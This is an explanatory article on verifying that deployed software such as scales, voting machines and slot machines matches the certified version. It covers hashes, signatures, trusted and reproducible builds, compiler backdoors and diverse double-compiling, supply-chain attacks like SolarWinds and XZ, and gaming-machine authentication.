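# Verifying that deployed software matches the version regulators certified

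## What certification covers and how a different program can end up in use

Many governments require software to be approved before it is used to run a gambling machine, count votes, control an engine or weigh goods for sale. A regulator, or a laboratory working for it, checks the program against a set of rules and approves it, and the exact program examined is called the certified version. The public uses other copies, on thousands of devices and sometimes years later, and the approval protects people only as far as those copies are the same program. Running any other program in place of the certified version is called substitution.

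Regulators of gambling, elections, vehicles and measuring instruments have all built ways to detect when certified software has been replaced, with mixed success. The problem is harder with AI. An auditor may test a model for weeks, but the company that built it usually runs it on its own servers, and users see only its answers.

### One program from source code to use

The program in a shop scale reads a weight from a sensor, multiplies it by a price and displays the amount to pay. It goes through six steps before it reaches the shop counter, and a different program can replace it at any of them.

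1. Programmers write the source code, the readable text of the program. An employee or an intruder can alter that text after the reviewers have read it, and a dishonest manufacturer can show the reviewers another text altogether.
2. A compiler translates the source code into an executable file, a long string of bytes that the scale's processor can run and that people cannot easily read. Anyone who feeds the compiler other source code or other settings, or tampers with the compiler itself, gets a file that does not correspond to the reviewed text. Some regulators therefore insist on a trusted build, in which the testing laboratory controls the compilation.
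3. The laboratory tests the file on a sample scale. The manufacturer may have prepared that sample specially and intend to ship something else.
4. The regulator approves the program and issues a certificate. If the certificate identifies the program only by a name and version number, any program that displays the same name and number will fit it.
5. The factory, or later a technician, copies the file into each scale. They can pick up the wrong file, or an old one, or one that somebody altered on the download server. Anyone who can open the case can swap the memory chip.
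6. The scale starts up and loads the program from storage into working memory. If someone has rigged it to start from a memory stick, it runs a different program while the certified file sits untouched in storage.

SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry specification for protecting software between author and user, divides that route more finely, into nine points of attack, and the same points apply again to every outside component in the program. SLSA mostly counters these attacks with records that link a file to its source code and the process that built it. Such records help little against a malicious producer, and SLSA offers no solution to that threat for closed-source software. Certification is one way to address it, because an outsider examines what the producer made, but the examination is useful only for the program that the outsider saw.

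### What an approval covers

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) is the federal agency that certifies voting equipment. A draft revision of the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024) describes certification as official recognition that a laboratory has tested a voting system in a specific configuration and found that it meets an identified set of requirements. Certification is not an endorsement or a federal warranty, and it does not cover the use of any component outside the tested configuration. A certified vote scanner connected to uncertified software is therefore no longer a certified system.

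For mass-produced goods, the usual form of certification is type approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which governs motor vehicles, defines it as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the applicable requirements. The authority approves a design, and the approval covers every unit that conforms to it, so the authority does not test each car. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity, which states that the vehicle matches the approved type and complies with the rules in force when it was made. The initial assurance that a particular car matches the approved design therefore comes from the manufacturer.

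No two brake discs are exactly alike, so hardware makers work within tolerances, and the question in the EAC manual is whether delivered units will fall "within manufacturing tolerances equivalent to those tested". Copies of a program can be identical to the last bit, so a software inspector can require an exact match. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises the rules for scales, fuel pumps and meters, comes close to requiring this. Its *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) calls for a new software identification after any modification and permits only versions that conform to the approved type.

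Because the match must be exact, correcting a spelling mistake on the display breaks it just as a new price formula does. To reduce this problem, OIML lets manufacturers separate the "legally relevant" software, which affects the measurement or protects it, from the rest, which they may then update without a fresh verification. Somebody still has to decide which software is legally relevant, and faults in the other software must not be able to affect it.

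### Fraud, error and unapproved updates

OIML calls for software to be protected against physical effects, deliberate modification, swapped memory devices and unauthorised updates. These dangers can be grouped under three causes of substitution, which differ mainly in whether anyone is trying to hide the change.

The program in use may differ from the certified one because of fraud or error. A person committing fraud will try to hide the change. A shopkeeper whose scale adds twenty grams to every purchase, for example, has good reason to make the altered program display the old version number. If a technician installs last year's file by mistake or a failing chip flips a bit, even a crude check will usually find the error, because nobody is trying to hide it.

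An unapproved update is typically well intended. The manufacturer finds a fault, fixes it and sends customers the fix before the regulator has reviewed it. The new program may well be better than the certified version, and the manufacturer may announce it openly, but the update still replaces a certified program with an uncertified one. Under the EAC manual, fielding a modification without the agency's approval is grounds for decertifying the system and suspending the manufacturer's registration.

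An inspector who finds the wrong program cannot tell from the mismatch alone which of these happened. The motive still matters to whoever designs the check, because a method that is good enough for errors can be worthless against fraud. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026), a guide from the association of European metrology authorities, defines protection as any means that makes a change impossible or detectable. A field check, in which an inspector compares the software on a device in use with a record of the certified version, protects by detection, so it works only when someone carries it out.

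### Hashes and digital signatures

An executable file may contain millions of bytes, so inspectors compare hashes instead of whole files. A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short value of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits in base sixteen. These are the SHA-256 hashes of two words that differ in one character:

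```
Hello   185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
hello   2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

The two hashes agree in three of their 64 positions, and about four would agree by chance. Changing one byte in a program of ten million bytes alters the hash just as much. A regulator can therefore compute the certified version's hash once and keep it as a reference. Years later, an inspector can compute the hash of the file on a device and compare it with the reference.

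The comparison is reliable only if the hash function is secure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies SHA-256 and related functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given hash, or to find two different messages that produce the same hash, which is called a collision. An outsider who wants to pass off a false program must match the existing reference hash, so a collision between two other files doesn't help. A dishonest manufacturer can use a collision because it writes both programs. If it can construct a legitimate version and a fraudulent version with the same hash, it can submit the first and ship the second.

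That danger is real for SHA-1, an older function. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) cites two published collisions for the full function, including one of a type that lets the attacker choose how each of the two files begins. Some regulators still use SHA-1. The Washington State Gambling Commission records SHA-1 and MD5 hashes of the software it approves, according to its *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads* page, and MD5 was broken by collision attacks even earlier. A cheat would need one pair of files that collides under both, which is harder than breaking either alone, but a regulator starting today would have no reason to choose them. SHA-256 has resisted attack much better. It has 64 steps, and *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) reports that researchers have found an actual collision only for a version cut down to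 36. Theoretical attacks on 38 and 39 steps would take more than 2<sup>100</sup> operations.

A digital signature ties a file to a person or an institution. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

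The meaning of a valid signature depends on who signed the software. In one arrangement that OIML describes, a trustworthy institution such as the certifying authority signs it, so a valid signature shows that the software came through the certifier. In another, which OIML gives as an example for updates, the manufacturer signs, and the instrument installs whatever passes the signature check. The manufacturer's signature can be valid even on an unapproved update or an old version with a known fault.

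Gaming regulators often say "signature" when they mean a plain hash. The Washington State Gambling Commission calls its SHA-1 and MD5 values digital signatures, although they involve no secret key and anyone with the file can compute them. A plain hash can show that two files are the same, but not where either came from. The EAC tells election officials in *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* that a matching file "says nothing about the legitimacy of the source", so the reference hash has to come from somebody the official already trusts.

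Some signature schemes may also turn out to be insecure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and built on different mathematics. They did not name any algorithm, so outsiders cannot yet tell which signature schemes, if any, are at risk. If someone could forge a scheme's signatures, a valid signature would no longer show who had vouched for a file, and any regime that relied on the scheme would need to re-sign its approved software with another method.

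Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a program is safe. If the certified version has a rounding error that overcharges every tenth customer, every exact copy has the same error. The copy's hash will still match, and the regulator's signature, if there is one, will still be valid.

### Identity and conformity

It is easy to confuse identity, which means that the program on the device is the certified one, with conformity, which means that the device behaves as the rules require. The European certificate for a new car attests both that the vehicle matches the approved type and that it complies with the regulations. In ordinary cases, a device that has one property also has the other.

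A scale may run the certified version, bit for bit, and still overcharge because its sensor has drifted or the laboratory missed a fault in the program. Another scale may weigh accurately while running a version with an unapproved fix. A hash comparison would detect only the unapproved software, and an inspector's test with standard weights would detect only the overcharging.

Inspectors check identity anyway because it takes little effort and lets them apply the laboratory's findings to devices in use. A laboratory can spend months reading code and trying unusual inputs, whereas an inspector in a shop has a few minutes and a few test weights, which will not expose a program that gives false readings only on Saturdays. If the inspector can establish that the scale runs the program the laboratory studied, the findings apply to that scale too, provided its hardware and settings are also those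 for which the findings hold. This is why certificates refer to configurations, and why OIML requires them to state the hardware and software environment that the program needs. If the laboratory examined the program poorly, its findings will be just as unreliable for every device that passes the identity check.

### Four questions to ask of any check

Regimes for checking identity differ a good deal in their machinery, but four questions bring out most of their strengths and weaknesses.

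Checking deployed software requires a reference, so somebody has to record exactly which version was certified and preserve its hash. If the manufacturer alone supplies both the program and the reference hash, a match shows only that the manufacturer has been consistent.

A government inspector, a local official, the business that operates the device or the company that made it may measure the software. The operator and the manufacturer may have something to hide.

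Under the basic solution that OIML accepts, a scale displays its version number when someone presses a button. For higher risks, the scale computes and displays a checksum of its own code. Both methods rely on the device's own software to report what is running, so a substituted program can display whatever the inspector expects to see. OIML also accepts a start-up test in which the instrument compares its own hash with a value stored inside it. This test will catch a decaying memory chip, but it won't stop a fraudster who replaces both the program and the stored value. The EAC advises officials to use an independent tool, preferably an open-source one.

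A hash check applies only to the moment when the hash is computed. Inspectors cannot use a hash taken at the factory to detect software that a technician installed later, and an operator who knows the date of an inspection can restore the certified version the night before. Even a surprise inspection may establish only what is in storage, when the program that matters is the one in working memory. For checks over a network, OIML requires the instrument to compute its hash immediately before sending it. In one of its examples, the inspector first sends a random number that the instrument must include in the calculation, which prevents it from reusing an earlier answer. An uncertified program could still keep a copy of the certified file and compute the correct answer from that. Remote attestation is intended to prevent this by having hardware beneath the software measure what the computer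 loads and sign the result.

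## Fixing a reference copy: trusted builds and reproducible builds

A reference hash identifies a compiled file, but the reviewers who approved the program mostly read its source code. If somebody compiled the file from different source code, every device in the country can pass inspection while running a program that nobody reviewed. The reference hash is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the reviewed source code produced that file.

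Commercial audits have the same gap. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Attestable Builds* that audit reports generally cite a version of the source code rather than the hash of the file customers receive.

Two established methods can close the gap. A laboratory that the regulator trusts can compile the software itself, or programmers can make the compilation deterministic so that anyone can repeat it and get the same file.

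### The trusted build

The EAC relies on an accredited laboratory to make the trusted build, and describes the procedure in *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* The laboratory first reviews the manufacturer's source code against the federal voting system guidelines. It must also obtain ready-made components, such as the operating system and antivirus programs, from trusted third parties and check their hashes to confirm that nobody has modified them. It then makes the build in three steps.

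1. The laboratory completely erases a computer, by a method that the Department of Defense or NIST has approved, and sets up the build environment on it. The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the machine.
2. The laboratory copies the source code and the ready-made components onto the machine. It hashes the source files to confirm that they are the ones its reviewers read, compiles them, and records the hashes of the executable code and the installation media.
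3. The laboratory installs the result on the voting hardware and hashes every voting-system file there. It then tests this installation.

Erasing the computer removes any rigged tools left on it. Hashing the source files prevents the manufacturer from switching them after the review. The third step ensures the laboratory tests its own build rather than a sample from the factory.

For example, on 25 July 2025 the American testing laboratory Pro V&V built software for Smartmatic's voting devices at its office in Huntsville, Alabama, with a Smartmatic employee as witness (Pro V&V, 2025). It used two Dell laptops, one to prepare a cache of material and the other to compile. The build record gives SHA-256 hashes for the two input archives, thirteen output files and images of the laptops' disks. The laboratory's records also show that people still do much of the work by hand. In the companion record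 for Smartmatic's server and workstation software, the hash of one public-key file has a stray "v" before its 64 digits, so a program that compared this entry with the file's actual hash would report a mismatch.

The tools on the build machine affect the output as much as the source code does, so their versions must be fixed too. VotingWorks, another maker of voting machines, lists its precautions in *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies*. Its build system installs an exact version of each tool and checks it against a known hash or signature. VotingWorks keeps its own snapshot of the operating-system packages so that later builds can use the same ones. It also gives the laboratory a list of third-party tools, with hashes, to verify independently.

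A trusted build convinces mainly the people who witness it. Everyone else has to trust that the laboratory compiled the reviewed code and nothing more. The procedure also accepts ready-made components, such as the operating system, in compiled form. The laboratory can confirm that it has the operating system the supplier ships, but it does not compile it from source.

Pro V&V's disk images would in principle let somebody with access run the build again, but the hashes might not match. The name of one server archive, `smartmatic-emp-server-applications-20250718_113423.tar.gz`, appears to record the build time to the second. If the build process also writes that time inside the archive, no repeat build will produce the same hash.

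### Builds that anyone can repeat

A reproducible build removes that obstacle. Under the Reproducible Builds project's definition, given in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of all the specified files. The program's authors or distributors decide which files count and which features of the environment must be the same. Those features normally include the compiler's version, because two versions may correctly translate the same loop into different instructions.

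Suppose the program in a shop scale contains this line of C, which prints a message at start-up:

```
puts("Scale 2.1, built " __DATE__ " " __TIME__ " from " __FILE__);
```

The compiler replaces the three names in capitals with the date, the time and the location of the source file. A laboratory and an outside observer compile the same source code on the same day. Their two files contain these messages:

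```
Laboratory:  Scale 2.1, built May  9 2026 10:15:00 from /home/lab/scale.c
Observer:    Scale 2.1, built May  9 2026 16:42:31 from /home/eva/scale.c
```

Nobody has cheated, but the hashes are completely different. To get rid of the difference, the two agree on a fixed time and give the compiler the file's name without the folder:

```
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1778284800 gcc scale.c
```

The number counts the seconds from the start of 1970 to midnight (UTC) at the start of 9 May 2026, and the compiler uses it instead of the computer's clock. Both programs now contain the same text:

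```
Scale 2.1, built May  9 2026 00:00:00 from scale.c
```

If the laboratory and the observer also use the same compiler version and libraries, their files should be identical. If a laboratory employee then slips in an instruction that adds twenty grams to every purchase, the observer's hash will differ from the laboratory's, and a difference in build time can no longer be the reason. Before the fix, a mismatch was not evidence of tampering, because honest builds did not match either.

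In large programs, such differences have many causes. Levsen's slide of common causes lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and then "all the rest". Hugenroth and colleagues add the order in which a file system lists files, the metadata in archives, and memory that a program reads before anything has been written to it. Some differences are deliberate. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes Rust programs that embed random bytes during compilation, as a secret that helps defend against denial-of-service attacks. A developer pointed out that users mostly download these programs already compiled, so the secret is public.

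Digital signatures are harder to reproduce. Typical signature methods need a new unpredictable number each time, and reusing one to make the output repeatable may expose the private key. If signing is the last step, outsiders can compare the unsigned files. But a manufacturer may sign one component partway through the build, such as the boot loader in a phone's firmware. That signature affects everything built around it, and Hugenroth and colleagues say it cannot easily be moved to a later stage.

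### How much software can be rebuilt exactly

Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux with tens of thousands of packages, measures reproducibility in two ways. The first test deliberately varies the build conditions to find out what can change the output. In an undated count for "forky", the next release, Reproducible Builds found that 95.4% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs passed. The second test recreates the recorded build conditions of each file Debian distributes and checks whether the same file comes out. Levsen reported on 9 May 2026 that this test reproduced 97.2% of forky's packages for those PCs and 98.3% of the packages that do not depend on the type of processor.

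The second test is easier to pass, but it is the relevant one for detecting substitution. A program that compiles identically twice in a test system may still differ from the copy on the download server, and only a comparison with that copy can reveal a compromised build machine. The average is high, but Levsen's figure for security updates to the current release, "trixie", was only 82.7%, with 15 source packages failing. The sample is small, but users have to install these updates quickly.

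Debian now requires new packages to be reproducible. Paul Gevers announced the rule for the release team on 10 May 2026 in *bits from the release team* (2026). Since the previous day, the team's software had blocked new packages that could not be reproduced, and existing packages that were no longer reproducible, from entering the next release. Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers may ask for an exception. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. Although Debian is not a regulator, it has shown that a large organisation can refuse software for not being reproducible without waiting for every package to comply. Hugenroth and colleagues count twelve years of work before the first fully reproducible Debian image.

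The best evidence on NixOS, a Linux system that describes each package's build environment exactly, comes from rebuilding old packages. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, took 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection from between July 2017 and April 2023. From June to October 2024 they ran all 709,816 package builds and compared the results with the files the project had originally published. Over 99% of the packages still compiled. Apart from a sharp dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% of the packages in each snapshot were identical to the originals, and the share was higher in later snapshots. Malka and Engelen (2026), in *Lila*, still give "over 90%" as the large-scale result for Nix. Because the project's own dashboards cover only part of the collection, they describe a new system for collecting reports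 from volunteers.

The Nix and Debian percentages can't be used to rank the two systems, because Malka and colleagues tested whether packages up to seven years old still built to the same bytes, while Levsen's figures for forky cover current packages. Malka and colleagues also downloaded the tools and libraries for each build from the Nix project's store, so they tested one compilation step at a time, not the whole chain from source.

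In one 2020 snapshot, the share of Python packages that were reproducible fell to 6% because an update to pip, the standard Python installer, had changed how it compiled files. This happened without any change to the packages themselves. The researchers also searched the differing files for typical causes and found embedded dates in 14.8% of them. Dates, build identifiers, environment variables and machine details together could account for only 19.7% of the packages analysed. The rest had some other cause, most likely harmless, but a backdoor would also look like an unexplained difference until somebody examined it.

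Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, checks many apps for reproducibility when it publishes them. Nanni, Malka and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed. According to a summary by Reproducible Builds, 83% still compiled, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed again. Most of the failures to compile came from missing dependencies, which are outside components that the build could no longer find. A voting machine or a weighing scale may stay in service for many years after certification, so a regulator that wants to repeat its build later has to archive the compiler and every component along with the source code.

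Even a recent build can depend on remote files that change. In May 2026, an Arch Linux user noticed that one server had reproduced the text-search program grep but the user's own machine could not. Reproducible Builds reports that the build downloaded translations, which had changed in the meantime.

Outside the curated Linux systems, exact matches are much rarer. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages, which developers publish in compiled or packaged form. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced byte-for-byte copies of only 15.4% and 19.1%, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report. The researchers' own tool ignores differences that it can prove harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source code. This is more useful for finding malware than for checking software against a reference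 hash, which requires identical files. An inspector who accepted near matches would have to trust that the tool had correctly identified which differences matter.

### A compiler that conceals its own changes

Even if a program's source code is clean and a hundred people have rebuilt it with identical results, all hundred copies could contain a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984).

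1. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers need an existing compiler to build it. The C compiler is written in C, so each new version comes out of an older one.
2. A compiled compiler can contain information that its source code no longer states. In Thompson's harmless example, programmers want the compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab. They first write in the source code that `\v` means character number 11, then compile it and install the result. They can now change the source code to say merely that `\v` means `\v`. The installed compiler supplies the number 11, which appears nowhere in the new source code, and passes it on to every later version.
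3. A compiler can recognise a particular program and compile it wrongly. Thompson rigged one to recognise the Unix login program and add a second password that would open any account.
4. A compiler can recognise its own source code in the same way, and insert both tricks into the new compiler that it is producing.
5. An attacker therefore needs to compile the rigged source code only once. After installing the result, the attacker restores the clean source code. Every compiler that people build from it with the rigged one will contain both tricks.

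Someone who reads the source code of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong with either, even though the second password is still there.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and Thompson describes having planted the bug. The fourth is the most fragile in practice, since the rigged compiler has to keep recognising its own source code while other programmers rewrite it over the years, although an attacker who is content with a few versions does not need the bug to last. Thompson's moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", goes further than the premises, which establish that reading source code is not enough but do not rule out a different kind of check.

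A regulator who rebuilds the software may still miss a rigged compiler. The definition of a reproducible build requires everyone to use the same build environment, which usually includes the compiler. If that compiler is rigged, they will all produce the same rigged file, so matching files don't show that the compiler is safe. A trusted build has the same problem. VotingWorks checks its copy of the Rust compiler against the checksum that the Rust project publishes, which shows that it has the official compiler but not that the official compiler is free of tampering.

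David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a reply in a doctoral dissertation of 2009. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s* and the second compiler *T*, and write *A*(*s*) for the file that *A* produces from *s*. The tester first confirms that *A* can regenerate itself, so that *A*(*s*) = *A*, and then carries out three steps:

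1. Compile the source code with the second compiler: *B*<sub>1</sub> = *T*(*s*). The bytes of *B*<sub>1</sub> will differ from those of *A*, because the two compilers choose different machine instructions. If *T* is honest, however, *B*<sub>1</sub> behaves as the source code prescribes.
2. Compile the same source code again with the result: *B*<sub>2</sub> = *B*<sub>1</sub>(*s*).
3. Compare *B*<sub>2</sub> with *A*, bit for bit.

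If *A* matches its source code, *A* and *B*<sub>1</sub> are two translations of the same code and behave alike. Both should then compile *s* into the same file, so *B*<sub>2</sub> = *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's tricks, *B*<sub>1</sub> does not, because the second compiler was not built to insert them. *B*<sub>2</sub> will not contain them either, so the comparison will fail.

The second compiler can be slow and can even have a backdoor of its own, provided the backdoor does not affect the compilation of *s*. To avoid detection, an attacker would have had to rig both compilers in the same way in advance. The tester can make that harder by picking an obscure compiler and running it on an old machine of another make, which also helps against the rigged hardware Thompson mentioned. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

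The method works only if the compiler produces identical output each time it compiles the same code. If it writes the time into its output, for example, *B*<sub>2</sub> and *A* will differ even if nobody has tampered with anything. A match shows only that the compiled compiler corresponds to its source code, *s*. Reviewers still have to read *s*, because a backdoor written openly there would pass, but they no longer have to worry about one that exists only in the compiled compiler.

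### SolarWinds and XZ

Two attacks of the past decade show where rebuilding helps. In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and used it to insert code into the company's updates without changing the stored source code. Many customers in industry and government installed the updates. Hugenroth and colleagues note that only forensic work on the build machines eventually revealed the change.

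A reproducible build would have exposed this attack if somebody had compiled the same source code on a clean machine and compared the hashes. Customers could not have done this because the software was closed-source, so the company would have had to rebuild it regularly itself, on machines the attackers did not control. Certification with a trusted build would also have helped. The laboratory compiles the software on a freshly erased computer, so malware on the manufacturer's server cannot get into the reference copy, and the manufacturer's infected build would not match it.

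The XZ attack, discovered in 2024, is a harder case. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Like many projects, it published its source code both in a public repository, where anyone can follow each change, and in a release archive for the distributors who compile it. The archive normally contains some generated files that are not in the repository. An attacker who had become a project maintainer hid a malicious file among them, creating a backdoor into vulnerable servers.

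Anyone who rebuilt XZ from that archive would have obtained the same backdoored program, bit for bit, so the build would have counted as reproducible. Exposing the attack would have required also compiling the program from the repository and noticing that the two results differed. Julien Malka, who led the Nix experiment, has argued in a separate paper that reproducible builds could have detected the attack, but that is true only if rebuilders start from the source code that people actually review.

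It can be difficult to tell which source code a piece of software was built from. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to trace 2,984 Python packages back to the exact state of the repository each came from, in work that the Reproducible Builds project summarised in July 2026. The usual method, relying on version labels, appeared to work for 85% of them. A laboratory that certifies software should therefore record a hash of the source files it reviewed and compile from those files, as the EAC requires.

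If the XZ attacker had put the whole backdoor into the repository, every rebuild would have matched, and only someone reading the code could have caught it.

### When outsiders may not see the source code

Makers of gaming machines, engine computers and most voting equipment keep their source code secret. Even if they make their builds reproducible, only people with access to the source code can repeat them. Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds as a substitute. These use a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot tamper with and that can report what was loaded into it.

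A machine image whose own code is public starts up inside the isolated area. It downloads the source code and records its hash before doing anything else, then compiles the program in a sandbox within that area. The processor signs a statement linking the machine image, the hash of the source code and the compiled file, and a public log keeps a copy. A customer who receives the program can check the signature and the log entry in almost no time, without compiling anything.

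The design needs the inner sandbox because the hardware attests only to what was loaded at the start, not to what happens afterwards. Source code can contain build instructions, and without the sandbox, malicious instructions could alter the part of the system that records the hashes.

In tests, the method added 42 seconds at the start and slowed compilation by about 14%, or by up to 68% with stricter sandboxes. It handled large programs such as the Clang compiler without changes to their code, which is much less work than spending years tracking down timestamps. However, the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer, whereas a reproducible build needs only one honest rebuilder. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining the two by running a reproducible build on processors from competing manufacturers. To forge matching results, an attacker would have to defeat every manufacturer's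 protections.

The system would probably have prevented the SolarWinds attack, because controlling the server would not have given the attackers access to the isolated area. It would mainly provide evidence in an attack like the one on XZ. The certificate would show that the program came from the release archive and not from the repository, but someone would still have to investigate why the two differed.

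Later work has extended the idea. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) makes the build system itself reproducible, so that outsiders can check the program that issues the certificates. *Attestable Audit* (2026) keeps the source code and compiled program private, publishing only hashes of the source code and build settings, along with a measurement of the result. A regulator could read the source code in confidence, note its hash and later confirm that a certificate refers to the same code. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes replacing trust in the hardware with a mathematical proof that a specific compiler turned a given source program into a particular file.

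Switzerland has avoided much of the difficulty by giving up secrecy. Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for several cantons, publishes the system's source code and build instructions. It carries out its own trusted build, and outsiders can compile the published code and compare their results with the published hashes, so they do not have to trust a laboratory or a chip. However, they cannot see which file the servers have loaded, so the comparison does not show that the servers are running the published code. The system therefore also gives voters codes on paper with which they can check that it has recorded their choices correctly.

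### Two version numbers in the Philippines

In the Philippine election of May 2025, the public could not trace the software on the counting machines back to the reviewed source code. The machines ran version 3.5.0, but the published report of the source-code review listed version 3.4.0 and a different hash. The plainest reading of the documents is that the country voted using a program the reviewers had not examined.

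The Commission on Elections said that 3.4.0 had been renamed. Pro V&V, which had certified the system, said instead that the report had left out changes made late in the process. Both explanations are innocent, but a renaming would have changed only the program's label, while late changes would mean that somebody altered the program itself after the point the report describes.

The hashes alone don't show which explanation is right. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but changing the version number inside the program does, just as changing the vote counting would. Renaming can therefore explain the mismatch only if the new number went into the software itself. Both explanations could be true if that number was the only late change, but then the report would have had little to leave out.

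With a reproducible build, a laboratory could test the commission's explanation in an afternoon. It would take the source code of version 3.4.0, change the version number to 3.5.0 throughout, compile it with the original tools and compare the hash with that of the software on the machines. A match would prove that the label was the only difference. If the hashes differed, the laboratory could compare the two sets of source files line by line and publish a list of the changes with their review dates.

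The mismatch does not show that anybody tampered with the count. If Pro V&V examined the late changes before certifying 3.5.0, the machines ran the certified version and the mistake was in the published report. If nobody examined the changes, the machines ran an unapproved update. A voter who had only the report and the hash from a machine could not tell which had happened. To prevent such a dispute, the authority has to publish the final reference hash before the election, together with the hash of the source code from which the laboratory built the program, and replace both whenever the program changes.

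## Signature checks on gaming machines

The software in a slot machine determines who wins and how much, so both the casino and its customers could profit from altering it. Manufacturers began replacing electromechanical machines with computers in the 1980s, and criminals learned to change the programs without anyone noticing, according to Toms's *Empowering Regulators with GAT*, a 2023 white paper from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI). Manufacturers, laboratories and regulators responded with signatures, most of them plain hashes. The laboratory computes a game's signature when it certifies the game, and inspectors later check the software on the casino floor against it.

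The law may require more than a matching hash. Under the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Inspection and Approval of Gaming Equipment and Related Devices and Software*, a casino may use only equipment that is "identical in all mechanical, electrical, electronic or other aspects" to a prototype that an independent laboratory has reviewed and approved. Only software could meet this requirement literally, since hardware always varies a little. The commission's staff must also inspect each slot machine, payment kiosk and machine-monitoring system on site before its first use and after any modification.

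The regulation does not specify an inspection method. An inspector can take out the storage medium and hash it on a separate device, or connect a laptop and have the machine hash its own software. A central computer can also run the check automatically over the casino's network.

### Removing the storage medium

The traditional method does not rely on the machine's own software to perform the check. *Remote authentication of gaming software in a gaming system environment* (Gentles, Ryan and colleagues, 2004), a patent application, describes how this worked when games came on memory chips. A gaming commission agent or casino employee removed the chip and put it into a reader, which computed a signature from the contents. The agent compared this with the signature of a master chip that the commission had approved. If the two differed, the machine went out of service and an investigation began.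 Sometimes tamper-evident tape held the chip to the circuit board, so that a later inspector could see whether anyone had removed it.

Games now also come on flash drives, but the routine is much the same. The inspector takes the machine out of service, switches it off, opens the sealed compartment that holds the processor, removes the storage medium and hashes it on another computer, then puts everything back together. Toms warns that handling can damage the medium and that the machine may not restart properly. The casino also earns nothing from the machine while it is out of service.

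The evidence is strong because the suspect program is not running during the test and cannot influence the result. If someone has altered a game and hidden a copy of the certified version on the same drive, a hash of the whole drive will cover both programs and will not match the reference. The inspector has to hash the whole drive because a tool that hashes only the files on an approved list could miss an extra file.

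The hash covers only the drive it was computed from. According to a patent, *Gaming device security system*, other hardware in the cabinet can change how the approved program runs. Searching for such hardware takes skilled staff and so much time that inspectors could check far fewer machines.

Checking the drive also doesn't reveal what is in working memory. The Missouri Gaming Commission's *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication*, a rule in force since November 2011, partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to design their machines so that approved tools can copy the memory. The memory's contents change with every game, however, so they have no single reference hash and somebody has to analyse the copy.

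### Having the machine hash its own software

The Game Authentication Terminal (GAT) is a protocol that lets an inspector check a machine without taking it apart. Hammer's *The Benefits of Becoming a GAT Jurisdiction* describes how the inspector plugs in a laptop or a handheld verifier with a serial cable. The laptop sends a command, the machine hashes its own software, and the laptop collects the results for comparison with the laboratory's values.

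GAT comes from the Gaming Standards Association, an industry body whose members include most manufacturers and some regulators. When the Gaming Standards Association (2010) set up a committee for the protocol, it said the industry had no accepted standard for validating software at the machine and that several versions of GAT were in use. GGB News' *GSA Announces Benefits of New Standards* reported that the association's later standards include a version that works over a network and a common file format for the results.

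Missouri's rule requires the communication port for signature checks to be inside the locked cabinet but outside the locked compartment that holds the processor. The check must run on demand without a restart and finish within 20 minutes, and the machine must store the results until the next request or a loss of power.

Because the machine stores the results, the inspector does not have to wait beside it. Suppose 20 machines each take the full 20 minutes to check, and the inspector needs one minute to connect to a machine and start the check. The first check is nearly finished when the inspector starts the last, and collecting all the results takes about another 20 minutes. The whole job takes about 40 minutes, compared with more than six and a half hours if the inspector tested the machines one after another.

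Toms suggests using GAT on new machines and machines the casino has moved, after a jackpot, and at random. GAT should readily catch the wrong file, an old version or an unapproved update. The inspector needs an up-to-date list of approved versions, because the hash of a version the regulator has since revoked will still match the original certificate. GAT is meant only for machines in working order, so checking one that has malfunctioned may require removing its storage.

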